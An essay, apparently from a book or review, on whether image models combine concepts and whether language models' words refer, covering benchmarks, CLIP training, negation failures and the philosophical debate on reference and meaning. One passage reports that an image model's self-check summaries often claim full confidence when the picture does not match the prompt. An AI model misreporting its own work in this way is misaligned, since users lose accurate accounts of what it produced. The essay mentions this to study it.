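In 2021 OpenAI introduced DALL-E, a model that draws pictures from captions. Given a caption describing a baby daikon radish in a tutu walking a dog, it drew a believable picture. Santoro and colleagues counted this as receptiveness because the model had responded plausibly to a new combination of familiar concepts.

A model could write that radishes are white and crisp after learning only which words go with "radish", but to draw one, it has to connect the word with a shape and a colour. For this caption, it also has to put the tutu on the radish and not on the dog, and its training data is very unlikely to have included such a scene.

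### How captions steer pictures

DALL-E treats drawing as a way of continuing a text. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, describe the steps:

1. One network learns to compress a picture into a grid of 32 by 32 image tokens. Each token has one of 8,192 possible values, much as a text token is one item in a vocabulary.
2. The training program puts the tokens of a caption in front of the tokens of its picture. A transformer learns to predict each token in this sequence from the ones before it. OpenAI used 250 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet.
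3. To draw, the transformer gets only a caption and adds 1,024 image tokens, one at a time. The first network turns them back into a picture.
4. The system repeats this 512 times, and a separate model picks out the pictures that fit the caption best.

The published pictures were therefore mostly the best of 512 attempts. They show what DALL-E could do, but not how often it did it.

The separate model, CLIP, learned to match pictures with captions through contrastive training. One of its two networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. Suppose a training batch contains three photographs with their captions, though real batches are far larger. The table gives made-up figures for how similar each picture's list is to each caption's list at some point in training.

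| | "a poodle on a lawn" | "a radish on a plate" | "a dancer in a tutu" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Photo of the poodle** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Photo of the radish** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Photo of the dancer** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The training program converts each row into probabilities:

P(caption *j* | photo *i*) = exp(*sᵢⱼ* / 0.1) / Σₖ exp(*sᵢₖ* / 0.1)

Here *sᵢⱼ* is the similarity in row *i* and column *j*, and 0.1 is a setting that exaggerates the differences. The probability of the correct caption is 84% for the poodle's photo and 98% for the radish's, but only 26% for the dancer's, because that photo is closer to the poodle's caption. The program then adjusts both networks to raise these probabilities, mostly by moving the dancer's photo towards its own caption and away from the poodle's. It does the same down the columns, to match each caption to its photo.

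DALL-E 2 and many later models draw by diffusion. Engineers add noise to pictures and train a network to remove it. The trained network then starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, while a numerical representation of the caption guides the process. In DALL-E 2, that representation came from CLIP.

Contrastive training is weak at teaching a network who is doing what to whom. The network can tell the three captions apart just by the things they name. It would have to use their roles if the batch also contained a caption with the same things in swapped roles, but that seldom happens by chance. *Can the Parts Fool the Test?* (2026) reports that CLIP was almost perfect at matching photographs with captions in general, but close to chance when the wrong caption only swapped left and right.

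### Early tests of combination

People who read "the flooben was on the demaglis" know that something is on something, even though they have never heard of either thing. The psychologists Conwell and Ullman (2022) use this example to explain the kind of understanding they tested in DALL-E 2 in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*. They chose 15 simple relations, such as "in", "under", "pushing" and "helping", and combined them at random with 12 objects and agents, including a teacup, a robot and an iguana. DALL-E 2 drew 18 pictures for each of the 75 resulting prompts, and 169 people selected the pictures that matched the prompts.

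On average, people accepted 22% of the pictures, but the rate varied a great deal even within one relation. They accepted 87% of the pictures meant to show a child touching a bowl, but only 11% of the pictures meant to show a monkey touching an iguana. DALL-E 2 also drew a spoon in a cup easily, but not a cup on a spoon.

Conwell and Ullman used this to answer the argument from the radish. They argued that combining concepts requires following the rules that relate the parts, as well as putting the parts together. If DALL-E 2 could draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon, it had probably seen many spoons in cups and hadn't learned what "in" and "on" mean. This is a reasonable inference about DALL-E 2, but failing on an unusual scene doesn't show that a model has no grasp of the relation, since it might learn to apply "on" reliably to some objects before others.

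*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) automated this kind of test. Each model drew four pictures for each of 553 prompts written from templates. An object detector checked which objects were in each picture, how many there were and where they were, and CLIP classified their colours. The automated results agreed with people's judgements 83% of the time, while people agreed with each other 88% of the time.

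For comparison, Ghosh and colleagues also had CLIP search a huge collection of real images for the best match to each prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct pictures.

| Task | Best image model tested | Real images found by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 98 | 89 |
| Two different objects | 74 | 22 |
| Two, three or four of the same object | 66 | 37 |
| One object in a given colour | 86 | 62 |
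| Two objects in given positions | 15 | 3 |
| Two objects in two given colours | 35 | 0 |

The models were poor at positioning objects and at giving two objects the right colours. Stable Diffusion 2.1 often swapped the two colours. Still, the last row is some evidence that image models do more than reproduce pictures they have seen. The best model drew the right thing about a third of the time for those prompts, although the search found no correct image for any of them, perhaps partly because CLIP missed some.

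DALL-E 3 did much better on Conwell and Ullman's relations. Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, reused the prompts, with some changes to get past OpenAI's content rules. For "on", "in" and "near", agreement between picture and prompt rose from below 40% to above 80%. When they swapped the roles, turning "a tiger chasing a rabbit" into "a rabbit chasing a tiger", DALL-E 3 did worse, especially with "chasing", "on" and "in". It did about equally well either way with "near" and "touching", where swapping the two things leaves the meaning unchanged.

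Fu and colleagues suggest that the swapped scenes were harder because they were rarer in DALL-E 3's training data. To check, they used a language model to estimate how likely each prompt was. More likely prompts did get better pictures, but the correlation was only 0.09, so likelihood explains very little of the difference in how good the pictures were. DALL-E 3 also did badly on most prompts with two relations, such as a spoon tied to a box that is near a cylinder.

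### What image models do in 2026

The failures that GenEval measured have mostly disappeared. The best overall score in 2023 was 61%, and recent models score about 90%. Some of the errors still counted against them are mistakes by the test. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 pictures that GenEval's detector had failed and judged 190 of them correct. Professional raters for *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) gave GPT Image 2 an average of 8.96 out of 10 for following prompts, compared with 5.48 for the first GPT Image.

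Image models still struggle with harder prompts. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 prompts written to test the limits of current models. One asks for 23 dice that add up to 131, another for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun, and another for a football team celebrating because it came last. A picture gets full marks only if it meets every requirement. The best image model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, managed this on 23.9% of the prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 on 14.9%. We would expect low scores on prompts chosen for difficulty, but these scores reflect two different problems.

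One problem is working out what the picture should contain. Hu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the prompts before GPT-Image-2.5 drew them. The share of perfect pictures rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. On prompts that require a calculation, like the one with the dice, it rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. The image model could evidently draw many of these scenes once the language model had worked out the details. On prompts that involve perspective and other spatial problems, the share fell from 18.4% to 12.5%.

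Language models can also draw by writing a program. GPT-6 Astra wrote web pages whose code produced the pictures, and 40.5% of its pictures met every requirement, though they were less attractive. Code makes some requirements easier to meet, since a program can draw exactly 35 objects by repeating an instruction 35 times. But the model still has to know what the prompt calls for.

Image models can now draw unusual role assignments, but it is less clear how reliably they do so. *ROLECUE* (2026) uses 192 generated pictures of one person acting on another, for example a person in red kicking a person in blue and the reverse. Human checkers confirmed who was doing what in every picture. The pictures were used to test other models, so this result doesn't show how often image models draw the roles correctly.

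Word order in a caption can still affect the picture more than it should. In *Order Is Not Layout*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested nine image models, all from 2025 or earlier, and found that they tended to put whatever the caption mentioned first on the left. This does no harm in a picture of a cat and a dog, but a clock face needs the 9 on the left and the 3 on the right. The models put the two items on the correct sides 80–94% of the time when the prompt named the left-hand item first, but only 14–28% of the time when it named the right-hand item first.

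The same researchers gave the models a picture of two animals or people and told them what each should be doing. Word order mattered much less here. Nano Banana got 96% right in the easier order and 92% in the harder one, and GPT-Image got 94% and 80%. So the better models usually gave each action to the correct character, even though they were easily misled about left and right.

Zhang and colleagues found that captions on the web also tend to mention the thing on the left first. This is only a habit of the people who write them, and nobody would call it a misuse of English to name the 3 before the 9. The models learned the habit along with the conventions, and captioned pictures don't show which is which. This is close to Gilbert's complaint about Lewis's definition, since a learner that registers only how people usually write can't tell whether an unusual caption is a mistake or just a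 departure from habit.

### Desks without lamps

Negation is a good test of whether a model does more than connect words with the things usually pictured beside them. People seldom caption a photograph with what isn't in it, so most captions that contain "lamp" accompany a picture of a lamp. A model that had learned only this connection would draw a lamp when given the caption "a desk without a lamp".

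Models that draw pictures from captions often get negation wrong. In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 openly available models on pairs of prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". To pass, a picture had to show the cup and get its colour right. On these colour prompts, the models' average accuracy was 85.0% for the positive version and 31.3% for the negative one.

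The second figure is worse than it may look, because cups come in many colours and a model that ignored "non-red" altogether should often have passed by luck. The 85.0% shows that the models rarely had trouble drawing the object itself. Apparently the word "red" made them more likely to use red, despite the "non-". With "near" and "far", however, negation made almost no difference (45.8% against 43.2%).

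Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, ran a larger study with everyday negative prompts, such as one for a rural road with no ambulance. People who checked a sample of pictures from two open models saw the excluded thing or feature in 87.3% of them. Models almost never reversed a pair of prompts by leaving something out when asked for it and drawing it when asked to exclude it.

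GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image responded to negation about three and a half times as strongly as the open models on the same prompts, but they still often drew what the prompt excluded. That comparison relies on an automatic score that agrees only loosely with people's judgements. Both models date from 2025, and neither study tested the strongest models of 2026, which may well do better.

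A chatbot has no such trouble with "without". If someone tells it about a desk without a lamp and asks whether the desk has a lamp, it will answer no. The image models' failure therefore shows only that learning to draw from captions is a poor way to learn what "without" means, not that a network can't learn it. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025) points to the same difficulty, that a picture can only imply absence.

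### Nonsense that draws birds

DALL-E 2 was bad at writing text in its pictures. In 2022, Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis asked it for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, and the subtitles were gibberish. When they used pieces of the gibberish as prompts, some gave fairly consistent results. "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced mostly birds. Daras and Dimakis proposed that the model had a hidden vocabulary.

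Others doubted it. Benjamin Hilton tried the strings in longer prompts and found that the subject of the picture often changed, for instance when he added words about its style. If a string meant "bird", it should still produce birds when the prompt asks for a cartoon. One proposed explanation was that the model splits an unfamiliar string into pieces, and that the pieces of "Apoploe" also occur in scientific names for bird families, such as Apodidae and Ploceidae. Raphaël Millière then showed that such strings could be made on purpose, by joining parts of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds into "uccoisegeljaros", which produced pictures of birds.

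Even if "Apoploe vesrreaitais" had produced birds every time, it wouldn't have been a convention by Lewis's definition. No one's reason for using the string was that they expected others to use it, and no group had settled on it over some other string. DALL-E 2 would have had a stable association between the string and a kind of picture.

If the explanation from scientific names is correct, the association did depend on conventions, because the model extended biologists' conventions for naming bird families to a string that looked similar. A person who saw "Apoploe vesrreaitais" on a museum label might also guess that it was the Latin name of some animal. That would be a guess about how other people use the words, and it could be wrong. DALL-E 2 had no existing usage to get wrong, because nobody used the string.

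The string would become conventional if enough people started typing it to get birds and expected one another to recognise it. A single person can also start a convention by defining a word for someone else, as with "drell". In either case there would be a use that a model could follow or fail to follow.

### Drawing better than judging

People can usually judge more than they can make. Someone who can't draw a horse can still see that a drawing of one has five legs. In 2023 Peter West and colleagues reported that generative models tend to be the other way round, and called this the "generative AI paradox". Models often produced text and pictures as good as people's or better, but they were worse than people at choosing the right answer from several options and at answering questions about what a model had produced. West and colleagues suggested that training a model to reproduce expert work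 may enable it to make such work without the understanding a person would need.

The evidence from pictures had a weakness, because one system drew them and others judged them. For example, Midjourney made pictures and CLIP had to choose among them. There is no paradox if one system draws well and a different one judges badly.

Models that read pictures have also improved. Griffiths and colleagues cite work in which people and models were about equally good at checking whether a generated picture matched its description. Elfatairy and colleagues compared eight such models with the majority verdict of three people, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. The best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 74.3, while individual people scored 65.6 against the majority of the other two.

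It reached that figure by answering simple questions about one thing at a time. When it had to judge a whole prompt at once, its agreement fell to 48.2. Rewording some of the simple questions negatively, as in "is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "is the bench wooden?", lowered its agreement to 66.5 and that of another model, InternVL3.5-8B, by almost 19 points. The person who asks the questions therefore does part of the judging by breaking up the prompt and choosing the wording.

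Some systems now check their own pictures. Nano Banana Pro shows users a summary of its reasoning that ends by comparing the picture with the prompt. According to *Banana100* (2026), this comparison occasionally leads the model to detect a mismatch and try again. More often the summary expresses full confidence, even when the picture doesn't fit the prompt at all.

This is closer to the paradox than the comparison of Midjourney with CLIP, because one system does both jobs. But Google doesn't release the model's full reasoning, and the model might write a confident summary after barely examining its picture. A fairer test would be to show it the same picture in a new conversation, without saying where the picture came from, and ask specific questions about it. If the model saw the mistake then, the problem would be in how it checks its work rather than in its understanding of the caption.

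### Whether pictures ground words

The blog post *DALL-E does symbol grounding* argues that DALL-E escapes the circle of definitions in Harnad's Chinese dictionary and meets the conditions for grounding that Harnad set in 1990. Harnad thought that basic words must rest on copies of what the senses receive and on detectors for the features that members of a category share. The post identifies the copies with DALL-E's pictures, and the detectors with the numbers that represent text tokens, together with the network that breaks pictures into image tokens.

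The second identification is doubtful. The network that makes image tokens learned from pictures alone, and it was trained to compress them, not to tell radishes from turnips. If DALL-E has anything like a radish detector, it must be in the transformer, which learned how captions and pictures go together. CLIP is a better example of what Harnad described, because it was trained entirely to match pictures with the right words.

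One reply is that pixels are only another kind of data. Millière explains in *Moving Beyond Mimicry in Artificial Intelligence* (Nautilus) that these models encode both words and pixels as lists of numbers. A picture file gives the amounts of red, green and blue at each point, and GPT-3 had already matched colour names with such codes without any visual input. If matching a word with one code doesn't ground it, it isn't obvious why matching it with a million would.

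But a person typed the codes that GPT-3 received, whereas the codes in a photograph of a radish come from light that the radish reflected into a camera. The photograph is therefore an index in Peirce's sense, and it would look the same whatever people believed about radishes. The fact that pictures reach the model as data doesn't count against it either, since the eye sends the brain a pattern of electrical pulses.

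Pictures don't remove every ambiguity that text leaves. A reader couldn't work out from books alone which of two mirror-image worlds they described. Captioned photographs wouldn't help if the mirror world's cameras and computers were also reversed, because the files would contain the same numbers. But people in the two worlds couldn't find out by looking around either, so the problem isn't specific to models.

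Millière also notes that researchers use "grounding" for several things, including links between words and perception, causal interaction with the world, and a grasp of what speakers intend. A model trained on captioned pictures has some form of the first. But it doesn't handle radishes or observe what happens when someone drops one. Harnad, who wanted words connected to movement as well as to the senses, would say it still lacks something important.

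The links that pictures provide help most with words like "red" and "radish", about which a text-only model has the least information. They help little with "without", which doesn't look like anything and which language models have learned to use from text.

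## Whether a model's words refer to things

Written words can often be traced back to the things they name. People who knew the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano called him by his name, other people learned it from them, and eventually it appeared in texts that language models learn from. So when a model writes "Peano", the word may refer to Peano, just as it does when a person writes it.

A word can refer even if whatever produced it has no thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine a page that falls out of a biography of Shakespeare and into a faulty photocopier. Shakespeare's name on the copies still refers to him, although nobody meant to copy the page. Referring as a speaker does may require beliefs and desires, for instance when a playwright alludes to a queen without naming her. Most of the recent debate is about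 whether a model's words refer, rather than whether the model itself does.

### Referring to someone you know nothing about

Philosophers long thought that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs about its bearer. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam persuaded many of them that what a word refers to depends partly on its history and surroundings, not only on what the speaker knows. This view is called externalism.

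*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2024) adapts one of Kripke's arguments. Luke has never heard of Peano until he reads a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The sentence is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. Luke then texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." If "Peano" referred to whoever fits Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. But the message is false, because it is about Peano, who did not prove this.

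In Kripke's explanation, someone first gives a person or thing a name, in a kind of baptism, and each later speaker picks the name up from an earlier one. Luke's use of "Peano" refers to Peano because such a chain connects it to him, whatever Luke believes about him.

Putnam made a similar point about words for kinds of things. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is another chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. The two liquids look and taste the same, and nobody on either planet knows any chemistry yet, so people on both planets believe the same things about what they call "water". But the word refers to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because those are the liquids people have been using it for. When chemists found that water was H₂O, they learned something about water and didn't change what the word meant.

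Putnam also noticed how much speakers rely on each other. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so their word "beech" must still refer to beeches. Putnam's explanation is that ordinary speakers defer to experts, using the word for whatever trees the experts use it for.

Mandelkern and Linzen use these cases against the argument that a model's words can't refer because its only input is strings of symbols. They agree that the form of a string doesn't determine what it refers to. But people used the strings in the training data to refer to things, and that history may settle what the model's words refer to, even if the model has no access to it. Similarly, Luke refers to Peano when he uses the name, even though he doesn't know its history and is wrong about who Peano was.

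Externalism also helps with the mirror-image world whose inhabitants could write the same books we do. A reader couldn't tell from the books alone which side "left" refers to. On the externalist view, the word still refers to one side in our books and to the other side in theirs, because different people wrote them in different surroundings.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community in the way that Luke does. Their main reason for thinking it might is that chatbots use language in fairly ordinary ways, though they don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. They also describe Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves, and he learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would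 probably accept that his words refer to things outside, so the example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that isolation from the world prevents reference. But Izzy is a person and presumably wants to get out, so his case doesn't show that words can refer when their user wants and intends nothing.

### What a word's history leaves unsettled

A word's history contains many things, and the word refers to only some of them. Ostertag builds an objection on this in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), starting from a theory of explanation. To explain why one thing happened and not another, we have to point to a difference. Suppose John has paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and his friends José and Maryan don't. If his friends never had syphilis, John's untreated syphilis explains why he has paresis and they don't, even though most untreated cases don't lead to paresis.

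In the Twin Earth case, the history of the word "water" explains why it refers to H₂O on Earth and not to XYZ, since only H₂O has been part of that history. But Ostertag asks why it refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Every sample that anyone has called "water" contained oxygen, so oxygen has been part of the word's history too.

Deferring to chemists doesn't easily solve the problem. A chemist who asks for warm water to heat a flask means ordinary water, with its usual mixture of isotopes, but may mean something more exact during an experiment in which isotopes matter. People would need to tell these uses apart to defer to the right one, and the simplest version of externalism was supposed to work without that ability.

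Ostertag is right that history alone can't fully explain reference. But the difficulty is about how people first made "water" stand for the liquid. Someone who picks up the word later doesn't have to settle that again, just as Luke didn't have to decide whether "Peano" named the man or his beard. A model might also inherit what the word refers to, unless picking up a word requires something models lack. Ostertag suspects it does, but accepts that a model's words could refer if models can have the right intentions, or if deferring to other speakers isn't essential.

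The linguists Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models* (2024), object to externalism more generally. They are internalists, who think we should explain meaning by what goes on in speakers' minds. They allow that Mandelkern and Linzen's argument has some force for names and words like "water", but doubt it extends much further. It is hard to say what object "democracy" or "love" would be traced back to. Words like "here" and "us" depend on who is speaking and where, and a language model isn't anywhere in the relevant sense.

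This is a fair limit on the argument, because training data can't pass on a fixed reference for "here" when the word never had one. A chatbot that writes "as I said here" may still be referring to a place in the conversation, but we would have to learn that from the conversation, not the word's history.

Baggio and Murphy also deny that words refer at all. They think people refer by using words, and that Luke's text message differs from marks that happen to look the same only because of what we take to be behind it. They ask whether a model would be of any philosophical interest if it had learned only from photographs of ant trails that accidentally spelled out English sentences. They think the answer is obvious, and presumably they mean no. But Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, since the ant trails have no history of referring to anything. If it matters whether a model learned from Wikipedia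 or from ant trails, then the history of the words it learned from matters.

Both sides want to be able to say that a model has made a mistake. If a model writes a biography of Peano and "Peano" refers to nobody, it is hard to see how any of its claims could be false. Baggio and Murphy therefore suggest that a model's text can be about whatever the same text would be about if a person had written it, such as electrons. We could then check whether a model's summary of research on electrons is true. Their remaining disagreement with Mandelkern and Linzen, at least over names and scientific terms, is then partly about whether to call this relation reference.

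### Napoleon the aardvark

Kripke himself thought history wasn't enough. Someone who picks up a name must also intend to use it for whatever the person they got it from used it for. If Kripke hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, a chain still runs from the emperor to Kripke's use of the name, but he is using it for the aardvark.

Mandelkern and Linzen accept that reference may require an intention, but think it could be something like an implicit intention to follow other people's use of the word. It can't be an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, because Luke would then be referring to Gödel. Small children refer to things without thinking explicitly about reference or speech communities, so such thoughts can't be required either. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have the implicit intention, and warn against asking more of a model than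 of a child.

Steffen Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025) that models can use words with their usual reference without the intention Kripke requires. He claims this only for names and words for kinds of things. As Millière and Buckner explain the argument, Kripke's condition was meant to ensure that later uses of a name continue earlier ones. Developers build models to reproduce patterns in human text, so on this view the models' design ensures that continuity without any mental states.

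The aardvark example is a good test of Koch's proposal. If a model is asked about Napoleon with no other context, it will write about the emperor, because that is the usual pattern. If a user explains that Napoleon is an aardvark and asks what he might like for dinner, the model will suggest ants or termites. In both cases it continues an existing use of the name, much as a person would who intended to go along with whoever was speaking. It doesn't usually take the emperor's name and give it to something else unprompted. So a model's design does seem to keep its uses of a name in line with earlier ones, at least in clear cases.

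Green replied to Koch in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025) that this strategy is needlessly controversial, and proposed an account based on J. L. Austin's work on what people do with words. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also disagrees with Koch, arguing that a model's uses of names don't join the human chains. It still reaches a similar conclusion, because it holds that the designers' intentions can make the model's outputs meaningful and true or false.

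In *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), Jessica Pepp drops the requirement of intention instead of looking for a substitute. Pepp argues that a name can keep its reference through mechanical repetition. According to Millière and Buckner, the argument draws on children's use of language and on cases of involuntary reference. For example, a man who mutters "Napoleon" in his sleep after a day of reading about the emperor has arguably used the emperor's name, though he didn't intend anything by it.

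Pepp still sees a difference between models and people. In a talk, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes two kinds of meaning. One comes from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produced the words, and the other comes from the language itself. Human speech has both, but a model's output has only the second. The sleeping man's words also seem to have only the second. We can say whom he named, but it would be odd to ask what he was trying to tell us.

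### The argument that a model's outputs are meaningless

Other philosophers think that words have no meaning from the language unless someone's intentions connect them with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A string of letters has no meaning in itself. People could use it in any number of ways, and conventions settle which meanings it has in a language.
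2. More than one set of conventions may apply to the same string, so the speaker's intentions have to determine which of them governs a particular use.
3. Language models don't have intentions of the right kind.
4. So a model's outputs have no literal meaning.

Their main example for the second step is the word "bat". Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and they naturally take her to be talking about that. Yet most people would say that what she said was false, and it could only be false if "bat" meant the animal. The situation and the audience both favour the other meaning, so Sita's intention must have determined what the word meant.

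The example of "boot" extends this to whole languages. If Sita says "There is something in the boot", she may mean a piece of footwear or, in British English, the luggage space of a car. Her intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. But she can't mean the luggage space when talking to Canadians in Toronto if she has no reason to expect them to realise that she does. Within these limits, Hattiangadi and Schoubye think every use of a word needs an intention, since the same sounds could always belong to some other possible language.

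They don't require Sita to think about conventions, because her intention can be implicit. She has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and she means the animal if the first concept leads her to say "bat".

Examples like these show that a speaker's intention can decide between two meanings, but they don't show that nothing else can. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves agree that a photocopy of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides, is meaningful. The photocopier has no intentions, but the copy preserves what Carson meant. So somebody must have had the intentions, and the process must have preserved the meaning, but the intentions don't have to belong to whatever produced the marks. An externalist can ask why training on human text couldn't preserve meaning too.

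If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, we have to explain why chatbots are so useful. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal that can fly. On their view, "bat" in this answer strictly means neither the animal nor the cricket bat. We read it as the animal because that makes the answer relevant and probably true, and we learn something by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They call this "ersatz meaning".

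### One word and many vectors

The third step of the argument is easier to test because it depends on how models work. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model handles "bat" as a token with a fixed number, and claim that it represents this token by the same vector whether the word means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If so, nothing inside the model could do what Sita's two concepts do.

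This is true only of the generic vector that enters the first layer, before attention has updated it from the context. In simplified form, each attention step does this:

new vector for "bat" = old vector + Σⱼ *aⱼvⱼ*

Here *vⱼ* is the information from word *j*, and *aⱼ* is the attention weight the model gives that word. As a made-up example, suppose the vectors had only two numbers, the first higher for animals and the second for sport, and that "bat" always entered as (1, 1). After "furry", which contributes (2, 0) with a weight of 0.6, "bat" would become (2.2, 1). After "wooden", which contributes (0, 2) with the same weight, "bat" would become (1, 2.2). Real vectors are far longer, but in this example the model would have two different vectors for "bat" after one step.

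Mandelkern and Linzen cite 2019 work that found such differences in BERT, an early language model, whose vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. They also suggest a test that needs only a model's output. If a model writes "Kim won't eat the kiwi" and "kiwi" refers to the bird, the model should give a higher probability to the names of other birds.

The fixed vector also doesn't explain why the model wrote "bat", because the model reads that vector only after the word is in the text. It chose the word because of a state it had computed from all the preceding text, which in the example above included a question about mammals that can fly. The model does use one stored vector for "bat" when it turns this state into a choice of token, but that doesn't show that it has only one concept, just as Sita's use of one sound for both meanings doesn't show that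 she has only one.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument would be stronger for a sentence that has no context. Most models that write text process each word using only the words before it, so if a text begins with "A bat", there is little to make the vector for "bat" more specific. The model might go on to write about either kind of bat, and there may be no fact about which meaning the word had when the model wrote it. A person who said "A bat" would normally have had one kind in mind.

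They give other reasons for denying that models have the right intentions:

- Tokens often don't match units of meaning. A frequent pair of letters such as "ee" may be a token. But a model can still respond to the words that its tokens make up, as it does when it uses "drell" correctly. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to a photocopier, which may respond only to patches of ink and still reliably copies words.
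- The same type of network can learn from proteins or brain scans, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that a language model has any way of registering that it is dealing with language. This is a point about the untrained network. Training on text changes it, and the result is very different from a network trained on proteins.
- Training rewards predicting tokens, so a model's only beliefs and intentions, if it has any, would be about tokens. This comes close to the redescription fallacy, because a trained model may do more than predict tokens.
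- A model picks its next token partly at random, and may give a true answer on one occasion and a false one on another. This is a real difference from Sita, who may choose among several wordings but wants all of them to say the same thing. How much it matters depends on how often the choice changes the content of an answer and not just its wording.

The clusters show that a model's internal states carry information about which meaning a word has in context, but they don't prove that models have intentions. For something like Sita's implicit intention, those states would also have to cause the model to write the word. The experiments that disabled the "concept" heads, which copy meanings, are some evidence that they do. Even so, a state that selects the animal meaning of "bat" is less than an intention to tell somebody something. The third step may be correct, but the claim about the fixed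 vector doesn't support it.

### Meaning inherited from the training text

Lederman and Mahowald try to explain how a model's sentences could be meaningful even if the model has no beliefs, desires or intentions. On the view they call "bibliotechnism", a model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, and the words it produces derive their meaning from the people who wrote its training data.

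Unlike a photocopier, a language model writes sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald therefore start with simpler programs. One picks words at random from a collection of texts. If it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word may have inherited its meaning from those texts, but the word order is accidental, so the sentence as a whole means nothing. Another program takes a sentence that somebody wrote and replaces the name in it. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false, but it is meaningful because the program reliably keeps the original sentence's structure.

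A sentence can be grammatical and still make no sense, as in "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a language model preserves grammar and also what they call intelligibility. It writes text that people can understand because it learned from such text, and it would write gibberish if it had learned from gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models respond only to statistical patterns that go along with intelligibility. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistical properties as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights as a model trained on ours and write the same things.

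But this example changes only what the texts mean. They still make sense to the people who wrote them, so the example doesn't show that a model is insensitive to whether texts make sense. Identical weights also wouldn't show that the two models' words had the same meaning, or that they had no meaning. People on Earth and Twin Earth could write identical sentences about their rivers, and externalists think those sentences are about different liquids.

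### Names that a model makes up

Bibliotechnism has more trouble with names that were never in the training data. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person, and use it to give true facts about them. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But probably nobody had called him that before, so the model can't have inherited the name's reference from its training data.

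In a harder version, a model has to draw a new picture out of typed characters, name its parts and describe the picture using those names. The parts didn't exist until the model drew them, so no earlier use of any word could have referred to them. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. The word "drell" doesn't raise this problem, because a user defined it.

If the new names refer and the model has no intentions of its own, perhaps the necessary intentions belong to people. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups:

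| Whose intentions | How they might help | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| People who rate answers during training | Their ratings bring the model's use of words into line with human aims | Models without this training can probably do the task too |
| Developers | The maker of a thermometer can intend every reading to stand for a temperature, even one nobody has thought of | Two teams might build the same model, one for chatting and one for measuring how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only one model's output had meaning |
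| The user | The user intends the new name to refer to whoever the text describes | The same prompt could come from a random process, and the name would still seem to refer |
| The reader | The words mean what a reader would take them to mean | Words that wind has made in sand would then have meaning too |

Lederman and Mahowald think the appeal to readers is the most promising of these. Their objections to it mostly rely on our judgement that the name would still refer in some unusual case. Someone who agrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye won't share that judgement, and can say that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody. A bibliotechnist could say the same about made-up names only, and still hold that the rest of a model's output is meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald mention this option, but count it against a view if it denies meaning to text that seems to have it.

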